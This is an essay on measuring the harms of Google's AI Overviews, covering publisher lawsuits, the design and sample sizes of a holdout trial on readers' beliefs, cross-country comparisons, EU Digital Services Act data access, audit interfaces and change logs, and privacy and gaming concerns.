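American publishers have done worse. On 30 September 2026 Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the antitrust suits of Penske Media and Chegg, a company that sells homework help, writing that their claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The companies had argued that Google takes their content in exchange for sending them search traffic and then keeps the traffic. The judge found that they had an "expectation" of visitors but no agreement with Google (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). He also found that they had defined the market too vaguely and hadn't shown that AI Overviews were a separate product that Google had tied to search (久遠, 2026, *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*).

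As this judge reads American antitrust law, publishers have no right to keep their traffic, though the judge doesn't dispute that they lost it. Publishers could also turn to copyright law. Courts deciding whether a use is fair consider whether it replaces the original in the market, and the field experiment is evidence that Overviews replace visits. But copyright protects a reporter's words and not the facts, so Google would be free to tell residents that four wells contain too much nitrate, even if one reporter had spent three weeks finding that out.

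## What would have to be measured

Researchers have measured how often Google's AI Overviews appear, how often they are wrong and how far a one-sided summary shifts opinions, but in separate studies with different people and questions. Nobody has tracked a false claim from the results page to what readers believe three months later. That would require five measurements: who sees which answer, what it says, what readers come to believe, how long errors go uncorrected, and what happens to the sites that supply the answers.

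Multiplying the best available figures for each step can give a total that is far from the true number. Suppose a million people look up the deadline for registering to vote. Of these, 60% get an Overview, 5% of the Overviews give a date that is too late, 30% of the people who see a wrong date believe it, and half of those still believe it when the real deadline passes. Then 4,500 people miss the deadline. But if each of the last three figures could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from about 560 to 36,000.

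Multiplying the averages also fails if the error rate and the belief rate are related. Suppose half of the voters live in places with plenty of election coverage, where only 1% of the Overviews are wrong and 10% of readers believe a wrong one. For the other half, the figures are 9% and 50%. The averages are still 5% and 30%, but 6,900 people miss the deadline. Only a study that records both the answer each person saw and what that person believed could detect this.

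### The best methods so far

Browsing records give the best evidence of who sees Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found an Overview on about 18% of its participants' searches. But the researchers had to infer what people did from the next address they visited. They counted a click on the Overview if that address matched one of its first three links, although the same page might also have been in the ordinary list. Browsing records also can't show whether anyone read the Overview. Surveys can reach a cross-section of the public, but few people could repeat the wording of an answer they glanced at last week.

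For the content of the answers, the best method is an audit like the one by Xu and colleagues. Such an audit uses clean browser profiles, so it shows nothing about real readers, and its activation rate depends on the choice of queries. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* relied almost entirely on marking answers by hand, because an earlier study of AI search had found a correlation of only 0.62 between a model's judgements and people's. Few teams could do that for 98,020 claims. A sensible compromise is to have a model check everything and people recheck a random sample, then use the sample to correct the total, as Agnoli and colleagues did for health.

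Randomised experiments give the best evidence on belief, but most lasted only minutes and used mock pages or assigned topics. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot instead of a search engine.

Much less is known about how long errors last. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, searched for information about the German government and got several Overviews that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that political searches produced fewer Overviews a few weeks later. The group had meanwhile joined a complaint to the German regulator, but couldn't tell whether Google had changed something in response or for another reason.

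A better method is to ask the same questions every day, as Full Fact did with chatbots, and note when each error appears and disappears. A one-day audit is misleading because it is more likely to catch long-lasting errors. If half of all errors lasted one day and half lasted thirty, the average would be 15.5 days, but the errors found on any given day would last 29 days on average. Even daily checks show only when the answer changed. Researchers would have to go back to the people who had read the old answer and ask when they found out about the change.

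The field experiment on clicks gave a good measure of the visits lost by the sites behind the answers, and British publishers should soon get figures from Google. Neither measures what reporters have stopped writing. Researchers can't count unwritten articles, but they could draw a random sample of towns and count how many council meetings each year took place without a reporter present.

### A holdout experiment about beliefs

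The most useful missing study is a holdout experiment, which would withhold Overviews from a randomly chosen group. The browser extension that Agarwal and Sen used in the click experiment could do this. But the main outcomes they registered were clicks, scrolling and time spent, and their final survey didn't test what people had learned.

In a trial of the effect on beliefs, half of the participants could see Google as usual, while the extension hides every Overview from the rest. The extension would save the text of each Overview in both groups, including the hidden ones. The researchers would then know which answer each person read or would have read, and experts could mark its errors.

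Before the trial starts, all participants answer questions about some forty topics that people often look up, such as vaccines, tax rules and local candidates. The researchers ask again after one, three and six months. When a saved Overview contains a mistake, they write a new question about it and ask the people in both groups who made that search. A survey question can prompt someone to search Google, so each participant should get only a random selection of the questions each time.

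Keeping people in a trial for six months would be harder than keeping them for two weeks. Agarwal and Sen saw a sudden drop in participants around day 16, when they paid the bonus, so a longer trial would have to pay in instalments. They also accepted only people who had visited Google at least ten times and opened at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days. This gave them plenty of data but left out occasional users, who may know least about what is on a results page.

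Phones are a bigger problem. The extension works only on computers, so people in the holdout group would still see Overviews on their phones. As Google merges Overviews with AI Mode, the researchers would also have to decide how much of a conversation to hide. If they discovered that a participant had just read a dangerous answer about a medicine, they would be ethically obliged to warn that person, even though the warning would spoil the measurement.

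### How many people it would take

Suppose a share *p* of people hold some yes-or-no belief, and the researchers want to detect a difference *d* between two groups of equal size. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the usual standard for significance. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). If half of the sample holds the belief and the difference is 5 percentage points, each group needs about 1,570 people. The two main groups in the click experiment had fewer than 400 people each, so they could reliably have detected only a difference of about 10 points or more.

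Detecting a change in clicks takes far fewer people than detecting a change in opinion, because each person provides dozens of observations by running dozens of searches, but has only one opinion about a topic such as fluoride. Agarwal and Sen calculated in their registration that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point change in clicks.

The figure of 1,570 also holds only if everyone with access to Overviews sees one on the issue. If only one person in five does, and it moves those people by 5 points, the group's average moves by 1 point. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, or about 39,200 per group.

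The saved Overviews can help with this problem. Because the extension records which people in the holdout group would have seen an answer on the issue, the researchers can leave out everyone who never looked it up. They need 1,570 people in each group who did, and have to recruit about 7,850 to find them. This works only if hiding Overviews doesn't change what people search for. Hiding them made no measurable difference over two weeks, but over six months people who got no quick answer might search again in other words. The researchers should therefore count only each person's first search on an issue.

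| Situation | Difference to detect | Recruits per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets an Overview on the issue | 5 points | 1,570 |
| One in five meets one, and the researchers compare only those people | 5 points | 7,850 |
| One in five meets one, and the researchers compare everybody | 1 point | 39,200 |
| The same, but the holdout group still sees half of the Overviews on phones | 0.5 points | 157,000 |

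The survey at the start reduces the required sample more, because the researchers can compare changes in belief. If the correlation between participants' answers at the start and the end is 0.7, the sample can shrink by about half, from 7,850 to 4,000 per group. But people's answers are less stable on questions they have never thought about, so the reduction would be smaller on the subjects where Overviews probably matter most. If a third of the participants then drop out, the researchers have to recruit 6,000 per group. That is feasible, though it is about sixteen times as many people as in the two main groups of the click experiment. If participants saw half of their Overviews on phones, this number would quadruple too.

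Asking each person about forty issues would help researchers learn whether people generally believe Overviews, because each person would supply many observations. It would also test the argument about correlated error. If that argument is right, the share of people with a false belief will vary more from issue to issue among those who see Overviews than in the holdout group, even if the average share is the same.

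### What even a very large trial would miss

People in the holdout group still talk to people who read Overviews, so Overviews can affect their beliefs too, which economists call a spillover. Suppose 20% of a country would hold some false belief if Overviews didn't exist. Overviews directly persuade another 5% of the people who can see them, and conversation spreads the belief to a further 3% of everybody. The trial compares 28% among people who can see Overviews with 23% in the holdout group and reports an effect of 5 points, but the country as a whole has moved by 8. Recruiting more people would make the 5-point estimate more precise without correcting it.

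A larger gap is that the trial can miss the effects of losing sources. Suppose the local news site has already cut the reporter who would have investigated the town's wells. A resident in the holdout group searches for news about the water and opens the water company's page. A resident in the other group reads an Overview based on the same page. Neither learns about the nitrate, so the trial finds no difference between them, even though Overviews may be why neither knows about it.

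Switching Overviews off for whole towns would capture some of the effect of conversation between residents, but only Google could do it. It would also take many more people than switching them off for individuals, because neighbours tend to think alike. If researchers survey 1,000 people in each town and the correlation between the beliefs of people in the same town is 0.02, the sample has to be 1 + 999 × 0.02, or about 21, times as large. To detect a 5-point difference, they would need about 33,000 people in 33 towns for each group. The trial would have to run for years to show any effect on local newsrooms, and it would still miss the damage to national sites, which lose readers everywhere at once.

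### Comparing countries

Google has launched Overviews in different countries at different times, and Aral and colleagues recommend using natural experiments like this where companies won't cooperate. France got Overviews only in July 2026. In autumn 2025 they appeared on just 7.4% of the team's queries in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia, compared with 55% to 70% in most countries that had them. Researchers could compare changes in French people's knowledge after the launch with changes in a country where Google did nothing new. This method can capture the effects of conversation and the loss of local reporting, because the launch affects a whole country at once.

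This comparison is weaker because Google didn't choose the countries at random. It may have waited longest where publishers or regulators were strongest, and those countries may differ in how well informed people are. Other events also interfere. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, and the campaign will change what voters know whether or not they read Overviews. French people could already use ChatGPT, so the comparison shows the effect of giving Overviews to people who already had access to AI answers. French websites may also have lost readers in Belgium and Switzerland before Overviews launched in France.

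Even a survey of 100,000 French people would cover only one launch, so it would not solve these problems. Researchers also need measurements from before the change. Website traffic records go back years, but researchers can learn what French people believed in June only if an existing survey happened to include the right questions.

### Research access in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders their strongest claim to the companies' data. It puts special duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include threats to elections, public health and media pluralism. Article 40(12) lets a wider group, including researchers at non-profit organisations, collect data the service already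 makes public.

The rules for internal data took effect in late October 2025, 20 months late. AlgorithmWatch applied that same week, asking how many people still visit other websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the Overview.

It is unclear whether anyone has received such data. In early September 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to study Overviews. Less than two weeks later, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any requests for internal data, according to a summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). AlgorithmWatch itself described only a request, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have been referring to that.

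Applications are slow and demanding. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team's request for TikTok data, submitted on the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator replied after about 80 working days and found that the team had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of its independence from commercial interests. Two members of the team had already taken part in a pilot project on this kind of request. Researchers also have to apply separately for each company, which makes it harder to find out whether Google's and OpenAI's answers contain the same mistakes.

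Researchers also have to describe the data they want without knowing what a company holds. The DSA requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that the catalogues are still superficial. The most valuable data may be from Google's own experiments. Companies constantly test features on random groups of users, and researchers told the EU that they wanted data from such tests. Google has very likely run holdout trials of Overviews on far more people than a university could recruit. These trials would probably show clicks and repeated searches rather than beliefs, but they could settle many of the arguments about traffic.

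Overviews are part of Google Search, so the law clearly covers them. How it applies to chatbots is less clear. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many of ChatGPT's replies don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the risks of those replies too, as part of a related system, but the Commission hasn't said so.

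### Audit interfaces and change logs

Audits currently depend on Google not noticing them. Xu and colleagues used a program that typed its queries one character at a time, with random pauses, and hid the usual signs of an automated browser. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, the company whose service Aral and colleagues had used to collect their results. European researchers are in a somewhat better position. In a decision against X, the European Commission ruled that platforms may not use their contracts to ban researchers from collecting public data automatically, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

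Aral and colleagues want companies to offer official interfaces through which researchers can send queries without legal risk. Such an interface could also show which model wrote an answer and which pages it retrieved. But an operator might give auditors better answers than it gives the public, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to run cleanly during emissions tests. Researchers could check for this by comparing the interface's answers with those that volunteers see in their own browsers.

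They also propose quarterly figures, by country and topic, on how often Overviews appear, how many sources they cite, how often people click and how many errors the company's own tests find. Independent teams would measure some of the same things with a set of queries, like the basket of goods used to calculate inflation. A fixed basket shows how Google's system changes, but gradually stops resembling what people ask. If the basket is updated to follow people's habits, a change in the results could come from the new queries instead of the system, so a good index would need both kinds. To weight the queries properly, the teams would need data on how often people type each one, which only the search companies have.

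A public change log would cost less than any of these measurements. It would give the date of each change to the model, its instructions or the rules for showing an answer. If researchers had known when Overviews on Covid spread, for example, they could have compared what people knew just before and just after. AlgorithmWatch could also have used a log to check whether Google changed its treatment of German politics before or after the complaint.

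The DSA already makes companies publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, along with reports by outside auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and have built a searchable library of them. The documents are useful for finding out what a company admits, but a company's description of its own safeguards cannot replace figures that others can recalculate.

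### The precedent of Facebook and Instagram

A large company has cooperated in this kind of research before. Around the American election of 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design experiments on consenting users. The trial in which Nyhan's team reduced like-minded content was one of them. Another randomly assigned more than 20,000 users on each network to see either the usual feed or posts in chronological order for about three months. The chronological feed changed what users saw considerably but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The academics took no money from Meta, published their plans in advance and had the final say over the content of their papers.

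The project still led to disputes over its independence and over what its results showed. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics could study only what the company allowed. Michael Wagner, a professor appointed as the project's observer, judged the research sound but called its independence "by permission" and did not recommend the project as a model. Meta also presented the early papers as evidence that its networks don't cause harmful polarisation. Three-month experiments on people whose friends all kept the usual feed can't establish that, for the same reason that a holdout trial of Overviews can't measure their effect on a whole society.

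The other dispute began in 2024, when Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made dozens of emergency changes to its feed around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news. The comparison group had therefore seen less of it than Facebook users normally would. The academics replied that their results still held for the period they had studied. That is true, but readers had taken the findings to be about Facebook in normal times. If Google improved its answers during a trial of Overviews, the results could mislead readers in the same way, which is another reason to want a change log.

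### Privacy, gaming and cost

Operators have some good reasons to be reluctant to share user data. Searches can reveal illnesses, debts and affairs. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and within days reporters had identified one user, a widow in Georgia. Google raises the same concern in a dispute over the EU's Digital Markets Act, which obliges it to share search data with competitors. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's complaint that it would have to hand over private histories "without sufficient anonymization".

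But anonymisation can remove what researchers need. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries from that data. Rare queries are the most likely to concern an obscure candidate or an unusual illness, where few other pages would contradict a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to let vetted researchers work with rare queries on secure computers that they can't copy data from. Many of the most important figures, such as how often Overviews appear on each topic, require no personal data. Platforms also told the EU that researchers couldn't be trusted with sensitive data, an argument that Bruns finds hard to reconcile with the companies' practice of selling such data to customers.

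Operators and auditors both have to keep some details secret to prevent gaming. If Google published its exact rules for selecting sources, spammers and propagandists such as the Pravda network would use them. A log giving the date and purpose of each change, perhaps published a few weeks late, would help them much less. If auditors published all their questions in advance, an operator could correct the answers to those and neglect the rest, so auditors should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

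Cost is the weakest objection. If each participant in the belief trial cost $100, an invented but plausible figure, 12,000 people would cost $1.2 million, which Google's parent company takes in about every two minutes. A holdout wouldn't obviously reduce Google's income, since hiding Overviews had no measurable effect on clicks on advertisements. The company may worry more about what the results would show. RTÉ reports that Google already complains that outside claims about its effect on traffic often rest on "highly incomplete and skewed data". That description fits much of the evidence, and Google could improve the evidence by releasing its own figures.
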